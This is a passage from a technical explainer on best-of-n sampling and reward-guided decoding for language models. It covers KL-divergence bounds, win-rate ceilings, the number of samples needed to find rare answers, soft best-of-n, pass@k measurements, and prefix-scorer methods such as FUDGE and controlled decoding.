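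For other cases Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base probability ε of the response that best-of-n actually returned:

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · ln{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}

The estimate treats the returned response as if it were the highest-scoring one, whose segment runs from 1 − ε to 1. The first term applies the continuous formula to the rest of the interval, and the second is that response's exact contribution. The estimate is close to ln n − (n − 1)/n when nε is small, and close to ln(1/ε) when nε is large, as in the coin example.

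At n = 10, the estimator gives about 0.36 nats when the four-reply program returns A, 1.09 when it returns B and 1.40 when it returns C. The average over the program's outputs is 1.075, much closer to the true divergence of 1.056 than the bound of 1.403 is. The estimate never exceeds the bound. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved it. A single estimate can be far off when the possible winners have very different base probabilities. The estimator also needs the base model's probability for the returned response, which an outside developer who receives only text does not have.

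The formula overstates the divergence, so graphs that used it to plot reward against KL never made best-of-n look better than it was, and sometimes made it look worse. Correcting the divergence strengthens the earlier finding that best-of-n compares well with reinforcement learning.

### A fixed budget for the whole response

The bound applies to the whole response, whatever its length, and grows only with the logarithm of n. Hilton and Gao report that reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiments typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. They calculate that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, and conclude that it suits only small amounts of optimisation.

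The limit on best-of-n's divergence matters most for preferences that affect every sentence. The divergence of a response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a fine-tuned model that differs from its base by 0.05 nats per token accumulates 10 nats over 200 tokens. A consistent change of dialect or reading level could easily produce a divergence that large. Best-of-16 diverges from the base model by less than 2 nats over the whole response, or about 0.009 per token. It can pick the most suitable of sixteen ordinary responses, but it can't slightly shift the style of every sentence unless the base model sometimes writes a whole response that way.

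### The ceiling on win rate

The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n response beats a single base response under the same scorer, with ties counting as half. Beirami and colleagues prove that this win rate is at most n/(n + 1). Their proof is algebraic, but they also give an intuitive argument that becomes a proof with a small addition.

Best-of-n's win rate against a single response from the base model is at most n/(n + 1). Suppose n + 1 responses are drawn from the base model, and best-of-n picks the highest-reward response from the first n while the last is its opponent. If no two rewards are equal, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). If ties are possible, breaking them at random gives the same probability. When the opponent ties for first place with k of the other responses, random tie-breaking makes best-of-n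 the winner with probability k/(k + 1), which is at least one half, whereas the win rate counts the tie as exactly one half. Ties can therefore lower the win rate but not raise it above n/(n + 1).

The ceiling on the win rate is 0.8 for n = 4, 0.941 for n = 16, 0.990 for n = 100 and 0.999 for n = 1,000. In the four-reply example, the actual win rates for the same values of n are 0.730, 0.850, 0.864 and 0.944, because the two replies being compared are so often both B. As n grows, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is the base probability of the best response. For the coin, this limit is 0.75.

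A high win rate is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. When ties are negligible and the same scorer both selects and judges the responses, best-of-16 wins 94 per cent of comparisons on any prompt and with any base model. Even a reward model that assigned each response an arbitrary number would produce the same win rate and KL divergence. Neither figure shows how much better the chosen response is, or whether a person would agree that it is better.

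### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible trade-off

For any given KL divergence from the base model, the tilted distribution, which multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)/β), achieves the highest expected reward. Best-of-n multiplies them by a factor that depends on how a response's reward ranks. In the continuous case this factor is n·F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the probability that a base-model sample has a reward no higher than r(y). The two procedures coincide only if F(y)^(n−1) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which means the logarithm of F must be a linear function of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for a single-step output with distinct rewards, this is the only case of exact agreement. The rewards then have a maximum b, and b − r(y) follows an exponential distribution.

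Real rewards rarely have exactly that shape, but the loss is often small. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution, a tilt raises the mean reward by √(2·KL) standard deviations, and best-of-n raises it by the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from a tilt with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
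| 100 | 3.615 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n achieves 91 to 94 per cent of the possible gain in each row. Returns diminish quickly. The first 16 samples yield a gain of 1.77 standard deviations, and the next 984 add only 1.48.

Mroueh proves that the square-root limit applies to every method, including reinforcement learning, if the reward under the base model has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The limit also follows from the best value of the KL-regularised objective, β ln Z. No policy can exceed that value, so any policy's expected reward is at most β·KL + β ln Z. The tail condition means that β ln Z is at most the base model's average reward plus σ²/(2β). The gain over the base model is therefore at most β·KL + σ²/(2β), which equals σ√(2·KL) when β = σ/√(2·KL). Gao and colleagues had earlier observed that scores under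 the reward model rise roughly with the square root of the divergence. Mroueh's result explains why better algorithms can't change that pattern, since doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence with any method.

Best-of-n does even better when measured by win rate against the base model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, note that a policy's win rate equals the average percentile of its responses among the base model's rewards. The policy with the highest win rate for a given divergence therefore tilts the base model by percentile u instead of reward, with weights proportional to exp(c·u). For large c, this tilt has a win rate of about 1 − 1/c and a divergence of about ln c − 1. It matches the divergence of best-of-n when c is about n + 1, giving a win rate of about n/(n + 1), the same as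 for best-of-n. The difference is largest at n = 2, where the best possible win rate is 67.6 per cent and best-of-n achieves 66.7. By n = 16 it is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

This result assumes that rewards are continuously distributed, which Gui and colleagues consider a mild simplification because the number of possible responses is so large. They also concede that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, because the margin of a win then matters.

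The strongest results on expected reward concern very long outputs. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that draws each token independently from one fixed distribution, with a reward that is a sum of token scores. The paper lets the divergence grow in proportion to output length and sets n to the exponential of that divergence. It shows that best-of-n and the tilted distribution then have asymptotically equal expected rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum over neighbouring steps. They show that the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by output length, tends to zero.

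These theorems explain why such a simple method competes with reinforcement learning, but they assume more samples than anyone can draw in practice. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs e^10, or about 22,000 samples, and a 500-token response needs e^50, more than 10^21. Best-of-n also comes very close to the optimum in Yang and colleagues' small illustration, which has three possible tokens, ten positions and n of about 3, but this is a single example.

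Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt at finite n, for rewards between −M and M. The bound has a factor of 1/√n, but also one that grows exponentially with M/β. For the four replies at n = 10, with the rewards shifted to lie between −1 and 1, the bound is about 75,000 nats, while the true divergence is about 0.33. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives finite-sample bounds for a variant that selects less strictly.

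Two methods can also have similar rewards and divergences while treating rare responses very differently. A tilt of the four-reply example with β = 0.303 has the same divergence as best-of-10:

| Method | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.028 | 0.962 | 0.010 | 0.982 | 1.056 |
| Tilt, β = 0.303 | 0.073 | 0.850 | 0.077 | 1.004 | 1.056 |

The expected rewards differ by only 2 per cent, but C is almost eight times as likely under the tilt. Best-of-10 can make C at most ten times as likely as it was, whereas the tilt makes it 77 times as likely and offsets this by leaving more of A in place. Yang and colleagues prove that if a method's reward is close to the optimum at a given divergence, its output distribution must be close to the tilted one in KL. When the two divergences are equal, as they are here, the distance is exactly the difference in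 reward divided by β, or 0.022/0.303 = 0.072 nats. The distance can be this small despite the eightfold difference in C because C contributes so little to the average, which makes the average the wrong measure for a user who wants C.

### What a low divergence preserves

Developers try to keep the divergence low so that the steered model retains abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether its arithmetic is correct. For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds it at 0.25 for n = 2, 0.47 for n = 4 and 0.78 for n = 16. In the worst case for n = 4, the responses with the property are exactly the lowest-scoring 63 per cent, and best-of-n reduces their share to 0.63^4, or about 16 per cent. If the property were correct arithmetic, the model would lose most of that ability at a divergence of only 0.64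 nats.

The loss will usually be much smaller, because the reward isn't perfectly opposed to the ability. If the reward is statistically independent of a property under the base model, best-of-n doesn't change the property's probability, however large n is. The effect of best-of-n on other abilities therefore depends mainly on how they correlate with the reward, which the divergence doesn't measure.

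Best-of-n guarantees that a rare failure becomes at most n times as frequent. If the base model makes a dangerous mistake on a given prompt once in 10,000 responses, best-of-16 makes it at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the reward model favours it. A low KL divergence alone guarantees much less. Suppose another method raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a billion to one in a thousand and scales everything else down slightly. The divergence is only about 0.013 nats, yet the harm is a million times as frequent. For the same reason, the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed quantities. A small divergence limits how far the average of a light-tailed quantity can move, but the average of a heavy-tailed one, in which rare extreme values dominate, can change enormously.

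The best-of-n bound also holds for each prompt, whereas developers usually report a trained model's divergence as an average over many prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. The trained model's figure is also estimated from samples, and Gui and colleagues warn that training that penalises the estimated divergence may exploit errors in the estimate.

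Their experiments suggest that even a well-measured divergence can fail to reflect changes that readers notice at once. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarisation using direct preference optimisation, a related method called IPO, and their own method, which teaches the model to imitate best-of-n. An existing reward model replaced human judges. At similar win rates, the two standard methods nearly doubled the average response length in some settings, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change. Best-of-n itself kept responses much closer to their original length.

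## How many samples does it take to find a rare good answer?

Best-of-n can only return an answer it has sampled, and the reward model does not affect the sampling. So the number of samples needed to find a rare answer depends mostly on that answer's probability under the base model.

### Why best-of-n multiplies no probability by more than n

The exact distribution of best-of-n, F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, gives a sharper version of the limit π_n(y) ≤ n · π_ref(y). If no other response ties with y, then F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_ref(y), and the difference of powers factors as

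π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · [F(y)^(n−1) + F(y)^(n−2) · F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)^(n−1)]

The bracket is the density ratio. It is a sum of n terms, each at most F(y)^(n−1), so the ratio is at most n · F(y)^(n−1). Since F(y) is a probability, the ratio is never more than n.

For a very rare response, F(y) and F⁻(y) are almost equal, so the density ratio is close to n · F(y)^(n−1) and depends heavily on the response's rank. Best-of-16 makes such a response more likely only if it outscores at least 83 per cent of base responses, and makes one in the middle of the ranking about 2,000 times less likely. A rare response that outscores 99 per cent of base responses becomes 37 times as likely under best-of-100. Under best-of-1,000 it becomes 23 times less likely, because a thousand draws almost always include something that scores higher.

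A user would usually accept any of several responses. Suppose these have total probability p under the base model. All n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n, so best-of-n returns an acceptable response with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. It reaches this limit if the reward model scores every acceptable response above every unacceptable one.

Reply C has a base probability of p = 0.001 and the highest reward of any reply the model can produce, so best-of-n returns it with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^n. That is 9.5 per cent for 100 samples and 63 per cent for 1,000. Returning C with probability q takes ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p) samples, which is 4,603 for q = 0.99. At 300 tokens per response, that is about 1.4 million tokens to answer one request.

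| Base probability | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

The cost is inversely proportional to the base probability, so an answer that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples.

### Why the KL divergence overstates the reach of best-of-n

At n = 100, the bound ln n − (n − 1)/n limits the divergence of best-of-n to 3.6 nats. Someone who knew only this figure could easily overestimate how often best-of-100 returns C, because other policies with a divergence of 3.6 nats return it about 62 per cent of the time.

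That figure comes from the two-outcome KL formula. Suppose a policy returns an acceptable response with probability q, and the base model does so with probability p. For an acceptable response, ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the sum of ln(q/p) and the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities within the acceptable set. The other responses split in the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

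KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + q · KL_in + (1 − q) · KL_out

where KL_in and KL_out are the divergences within the two sets. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the policy keeps the base model's proportions inside each set. The first two terms are therefore the smallest divergence at which any policy can reach q. For p = 0.001 and q = 0.62, they are 0.62 · ln 620 = 3.99 and 0.38 · ln(0.38/0.999) = −0.37, which add up to 3.62 nats.

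The looseness of the bound explains only part of the gap between 62 and 9.5 per cent. In the four-reply example, the true divergence of best-of-100 is 1.44 nats, and a policy that used all of it to raise the probability of C would return C about 30 per cent of the time. Most of best-of-100's divergence comes from replacing A with B. Raising C to 9.5 per cent while keeping the other replies in their original proportions would take only 0.34 nats.

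The gap grows as the answer becomes rarer:

| Base probability | Highest chance with best-of-100 | Highest chance at 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 31% |

The divergence depends on the logarithm of an answer's base probability p, whereas the chance of drawing a rare answer is proportional to p. A developer who wants to know whether best-of-n can serve an unusual preference should therefore estimate p, because the divergence is a poor guide.

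Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a rule that links divergence to sample size. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by drawing from another and weighting each draw by its density ratio. They show that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about exp(KL) samples. For a target that always replies with C, this is e^6.91, or about 1,000, as calculated above. The rule works well when most of the target's responses have a log density ratio near the average, but it can mislead when a few have a much higher one. The tilt with β = 0.303 has a divergence of 1.056 nats, which suggests about three samples. But it returns C 7.7 per cent of the time, and any method that selects among base samples needs about 80 draws to match that.

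### Sampling until a response is good enough

Best-of-n draws the same number of responses whether the first is excellent or all of them are poor. Rewind-and-repeat, which Beirami and colleagues compare with best-of-n, draws one response at a time until one's reward reaches a threshold. This is rejection sampling with the reward as the test. If a base response passes with probability w, the method takes 1/w draws on average. It multiplies the probability of every passing response by 1/w and sets the rest to zero, so its divergence from the base model is exactly ln(1/w).

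With a threshold of 2, only C passes in the four-reply example, so the program always returns C. This takes 1,000 draws on average and gives a divergence of 6.91 nats. Half of all requests finish within 693 draws, but one in a hundred takes more than 4,603, so a real service would have to limit the number of draws per request.

A method that draws responses from the base model and returns one of them can multiply a response's probability by at most its average number of draws. Let M be the number of draws, which may depend on the responses drawn so far. By Wald's identity, a response y appears an average of E[M] · π_ref(y) times. The method can return y only if y appears at least once, so its probability of returning y is at most this average, and the density ratio is at most E[M]. Rewind-and-repeat reaches this limit for every response that passes, while best-of-n falls short of its limit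 of n even for C.

The disadvantage of rewind-and-repeat is that it has a larger divergence than best-of-n for the same win rate. Ignoring ties, best-of-16 has a win rate of 94.1 per cent and a divergence of 1.84 nats. Rewind-and-repeat with an average of 16 draws wins 96.9 per cent of comparisons, but its divergence is 2.77 nats. With a threshold that lowers its divergence to 1.84 nats, it wins 92.0 per cent and needs only 6.3 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n has the better trade-off between reward and divergence, but that rewind-and-repeat raises reward more for a given amount of computation.

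Rewind-and-repeat also makes its divergence easy to estimate. If a run stops at draw M, Beirami and colleagues' estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw passes. The term 1/k appears only when the first k draws fail, which has probability (1 − w)^k. Summing (1 − w)^k/k over k gives ln(1/w), which is the divergence, so the estimate is correct on average. It requires only a count of draws, so an outside developer who sees only text can compute it.

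### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses, as ordinary best-of-n does, but picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/β). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero, and the base model as β grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for a fixed β, the method's output distribution converges to the tilted distribution as n increases.

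The tilted distribution's normaliser, Z, is the average of the weights exp(r(y)/β) over base responses. Soft best-of-n in effect replaces Z with the average weight of the n responses it draws, which gets closer to Z as n grows. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution relative to soft best-of-n is at most ln(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. For large n, this bound falls in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

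Convergence is slower for stronger tilts. In the four-reply example, V is 0.28 at β = 1, so ten samples bring the divergence below 0.03 nats. At β = 0.1, where the tilt returns C 98.7 per cent of the time, V is 972. With ten samples the divergence is between 4.48 and 4.59 nats, because ten draws include C only 1 per cent of the time. It takes 10,000 samples to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats.

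For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper gives a rule for choosing β. The divergence from the tilt stays below ε if exp(1/β) is at most 1 + 4nε, where exp(1/β) is the weight of a response with reward 1 relative to one with reward 0. With ε = 0.1, 16 samples can accurately imitate a tilt that favours the best responses over the worst by a factor of 7.4, and 1,000 samples a factor of 401. The strongest tilt the rule allows thus grows roughly in proportion to n, consistent with the n-fold limit.

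Soft best-of-n adds control over the trade-off between reward and divergence. In the paper's example with three outcomes, whose base probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the best possible reward for its divergence until n is about 50. Soft best-of-n can stay close to the optimum with fewer samples if β isn't too small. But soft best-of-n finds rare answers no more often than best-of-n, because it chooses from the same draws.

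### The effect of length

The same paper uses a simple model to show how response length affects the number of samples needed. A response consists of m symbols drawn independently from one distribution, and its reward is the average of the symbols' rewards, each between 0 and 1. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, tilting the whole response gives the same distribution as tilting each symbol separately, once β is rescaled. However, the two approaches need very different numbers of samples.

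Suppose that, on average, half of the symbols in a base model's responses are good, and a user wants a response in which 70 per cent are good. In long responses, the proportion of good symbols is rarely far from the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a response of m symbols beats the average by at least ε is no more than exp(−2mε²). With ε = 0.2 and m = 50, this bound is e^−4, or about one in 55, so best-of-n needs at least 28 samples for an even chance of success. With m = 200, the bound is e^−16, and the minimum rises to about 4.4 million samples. For a fixed gain per symbol, the number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the response.

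Selecting symbol by symbol avoids this growth. If the program draws two candidates for each position and keeps the better one, a symbol is good unless both candidates are bad, so 75 per cent of symbols are good on average, whatever the length. A response of 200 symbols takes only 400 symbol draws. The n-fold limit still applies at each position, so selection can at most double a symbol's probability, but these factors multiply, and a 200-symbol response can become up to 2^200 times as likely. The steered model also diverges far from the base model, by 26 nats over the 200 symbols.

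The paper acknowledges that language models do not draw tokens independently and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive. A token's value usually depends on what follows it, so a program that selects token by token needs a way to score unfinished text. It also has to run the reward model at every step, which can take too much computation to be practical.

### Measured success on problems with checkable answers

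The most extensive measurements come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from several models. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a later set of 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems.

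| Model and task | Attempts | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | Brown and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | Brown and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (competition mathematics) | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | Brown and colleagues |
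| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 88% | Bay and Yearick |

Small models can evidently produce correct answers that almost never appear in a single attempt. Some of these answers might be lucky guesses, since the mathematics checker tests only the final result. Brown and colleagues therefore read 105 chains of reasoning that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on grade-school problems, and judged over 90 per cent of them sound. Repeated sampling can also save money when attempts are cheap. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of issues for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

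None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the training data. That many failures on a problem make a success probability above about 0.03 per cent unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Pythia-160M solved only 57 per cent of MATH problems in 10,000 attempts because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. If every problem had the average success probability of 0.27 per cent, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k implies that the model would have solved practically all of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and found that each problem followed the formula, but the average improved much more slowly, as a power of k, because some problems had tiny success probabilities.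 For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts, whereas a single extra attempt would halve it if every problem had a probability of one half.

The formula also assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent. Bay and Yearick checked this across five sessions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found that a problem's success rate hardly varied between sessions beyond sampling noise.

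A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to how many samples a particular unusual request will need, and extrapolating the average is risky too. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested forecasts against 10,000 real samples per problem. The most common method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, predicted poorly from few samples. They got better predictions by fitting a distribution of problem difficulties and sampling more from the hardest problems. Their method assumes that every problem has a success probability above zero, so it cannot identify impossible problems.

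*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that with n attempts per problem, even an unlimited number of problems does not generally determine pass@k for k above n. Suppose a model solves half the problems when given one attempt at each. A second attempt would raise the total to 75 per cent if the model has a one-half chance of solving each problem, but would leave it at 50 per cent if the model always solves half of them and never solves the rest.

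### Finding an answer is different from choosing it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it assumes a perfect checker. Proof checkers come close to that standard. Test suites are less reliable, and Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. Without a checker, a system has to choose one answer by a vote or a learned reward, and its success rate can be far below pass@k.

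Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 per cent of MATH problems with 100 samples per problem, and for 98.4 per cent with 10,000. They also tested selecting a final answer by majority voting, a reward model, or both. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent accuracy. The extra samples included correct answers to many more problems, but the methods rarely chose them.

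Bay and Yearick explain that as samples accumulate, voting settles on the model's most common answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and one wrong answer has 0.3, drawing more samples makes the correct answer almost certain to appear but also to lose the vote. In their data from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at least one attempt was correct on 88 per cent of problems, but voting accuracy reached only 45 per cent and hardly improved after 64 samples.

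A reward model can pick a rare correct answer that a vote would miss, but only if it scores that answer above every wrong answer drawn. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) models success with two terms, one for whether a correct response appears and one for whether the scorer selects it. The sample counts calculated for reply C assume a reward model that always ranks C first. Preferences about tone, dialect or values can rarely be checked automatically, so 4,603 samples is a minimum for a 99 per cent chance of returning a one-in-a-thousand answer that meets them.

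## How does reward-guided decoding steer a response token by token?

Best-of-n scores a response only when it is complete, so it uses as much compute on a response that went wrong in the first sentence as on a good one. Reward-guided decoding instead uses a prefix scorer to evaluate the unfinished response at each token, and makes the more promising tokens more likely. What the scorer should estimate can be defined exactly but is infeasible to compute, and practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

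### The exact rule for one token

The target is the tilted distribution, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Let s be a prefix, meaning an unfinished response. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all complete responses that begin with s gives

π_β(s) = π_ref(s) · V(s) / Z

where V(s) is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's completions of s. The tilted probability of the next token v is π_β(sv)/π_β(s), where sv is the prefix with v added. Z cancels, which leaves

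π_β(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · V(sv) / V(s)

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder only has to multiply each candidate's base probability by V(sv) and rescale. When the factors V(sv)/V(s) are multiplied over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so sampling this way is exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) starts from this sampling rule.

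Suppose replies have two tokens. The base model picks token a first with probability 0.9 and token b with probability 0.1. After a, the reward is always 0. After b, it is 2 or 0 with equal probability. At β = 1, V(a) = e^0 = 1 and V(b) = (e^2 + e^0)/2 = 4.19. Multiplying each value by the token's base probability gives 0.9 and 0.419, so the exact rule picks b first with probability 0.419/1.319 = 0.318.

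A token's weight depends on the average of the exponentiated rewards of its completions, which is never less than the exponential of their average reward. Exponentiating the average reward instead can therefore underestimate the weight. The mean reward after b is 1, and e^1 = 2.72, so this shortcut gives b a probability of 0.272/1.172 = 0.232, which is too low.

The exact rule in effect gives b a soft value of ln 4.19 = 1.43 points of reward. If the decoder also steers the second token, it reaches the good ending 88 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 1.76 and a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. Subtracting the divergence from the average reward gives the soft value of 1.43. The mean reward of 1 would be the right value for b only if the base model generated the second token without steering.

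The two rules differ most when a prefix has a small chance of leading to a large reward. Suppose one completion in 100 after b has a reward of 10 and the rest have 0. The mean reward is 0.1, so the shortcut multiplies b's probability by 1.1 before rescaling, while the exact factor is about 221. Responses start with b 96 per cent of the time under the exact rule and 11 per cent of the time under the shortcut. A decoder guided by mean reward can therefore miss openings that lead to rare good answers.

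### Predicting an attribute before the text is finished

The rule is simpler when the requirement is a yes-or-no attribute, such as formality. Responses with the attribute get a weight of 1 and all others get 0, so V(s) is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem and trains a classifier to estimate this probability. It splits each labelled text into all its prefixes and gives every prefix the label of the finished text, so the classifier learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, not whether the prefix already does.

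Because of this, the decoder can plan ahead. In one example, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the decoder could have written "clear" at once, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would be the tenth syllable.

Yang and Klein tested their method, FUDGE, on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, the program had to write a second line of ten syllables in iambic metre that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. According to a rule-based checker, the base model, GPT-2 Medium, never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21 per cent of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45 per cent of the time, mostly because the checker was so narrow. FUDGE's lines were less grammatical than the base model's, scoring 0.44 against 0.52 on an automatic measure.

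FUDGE cannot guarantee that the output will have the desired attribute, because the classifier makes mistakes. It also can choose only from the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step.

### Controlled decoding

Most preferences are a matter of degree, so the scorer has to predict a reward. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a prefix scorer to estimate the mean reward the base model would earn if it finished the response. At each step, their objective is λ times the expected gain in this mean reward, minus the KL divergence of the next-token distribution from the base model's. The best policy for this objective multiplies each token's base probability by exp(λ · mean reward) and rescales. With λ = 1/β, this is the shortcut from the two-token example. The objective assumes that the base model will write everything after the current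 token, and Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this is more restrictive than the whole-response objective of RLHF.

CD-FUDGE and CD-Q are two ways to train the scorer. CD-FUDGE samples complete responses from the base model, scores them, and fits the scorer's estimate for every prefix to the final reward. Since the fit minimises squared error, each estimate approaches the mean final reward for its prefix. CD-Q fits the estimate for each prefix to the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the true reward only at the end of the response. In the two-token example, the target after b would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model didn't write, but it needs the base model's token probabilities during training.

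The trained scorer can be used to steer decoding in two ways. Token-wise decoding applies the multiplication rule at each step. Blockwise best-of-K draws K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats until the response ends. If a single block covers the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-n.

The KL bound for best-of-n applies to each block, so with K candidates per block, the bound for the whole response is the number of blocks times (ln K − (K − 1)/K). Three blocks with K = 6 give 2.88 nats, close to the 2.93 nats of best-of-50, but the largest possible density ratio is 6^3 = 216, compared with 50 for best-of-50. Users also see text sooner, because the program can show each block as soon as it has chosen it.

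### What the controlled-decoding experiments found

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. They compared their decoders with best-of-K and three fine-tuning methods: reinforcement learning with PPO, direct preference optimisation and IPO.

The first experiment rewarded long replies in Reddit conversations, because length is easy to measure without relying on an imperfect reward model. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 had nearly the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Token-wise decoding had a better trade-off between length and divergence than all the fine-tuned models. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q, probably because its length predictions were noisier.

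The second experiment rewarded helpful and harmless replies, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Token-wise decoding improved little on the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise decoding helped substantially but didn't match best-of-K. Blockwise CD-Q also fell short of best-of-K on summaries of Reddit posts, although it beat IPO.

Scorer quality may explain why the results for length and helpfulness differ. On 1,500 pairs of complete replies, the reward model picked the reply people preferred 71 per cent of the time, and the two prefix scorers did so 63 per cent of the time. Best-of-K uses the reward model directly, whereas controlled decoding uses a less accurate approximation of it that must also judge unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to noisy training data.

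Larger blocks gave better trade-offs between win rate and divergence, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested. This fits the same explanation, since longer blocks give the scorer more text to evaluate and require fewer selections that could be wrong.

Mudgal and colleagues also tested how easily the scorer could be reused. When they switched to larger PaLM 2 base models without retraining the scorer, blockwise CD-Q matched best-of-K on length and helpfulness. In another experiment, they combined a helpfulness scorer with a length penalty during decoding. This kept replies near their original length but made them somewhat less helpful, and the new combination required no training. A frozen model needs this flexibility to serve groups with different priorities.

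### Using a response-level reward model on fragments

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, instead of a prefix scorer. The reward model scores the text so far with each of the k most probable next tokens appended in turn. The decoder adds w times this reward to the base model's score for the token, then either picks the token with the highest total or samples from the candidates.

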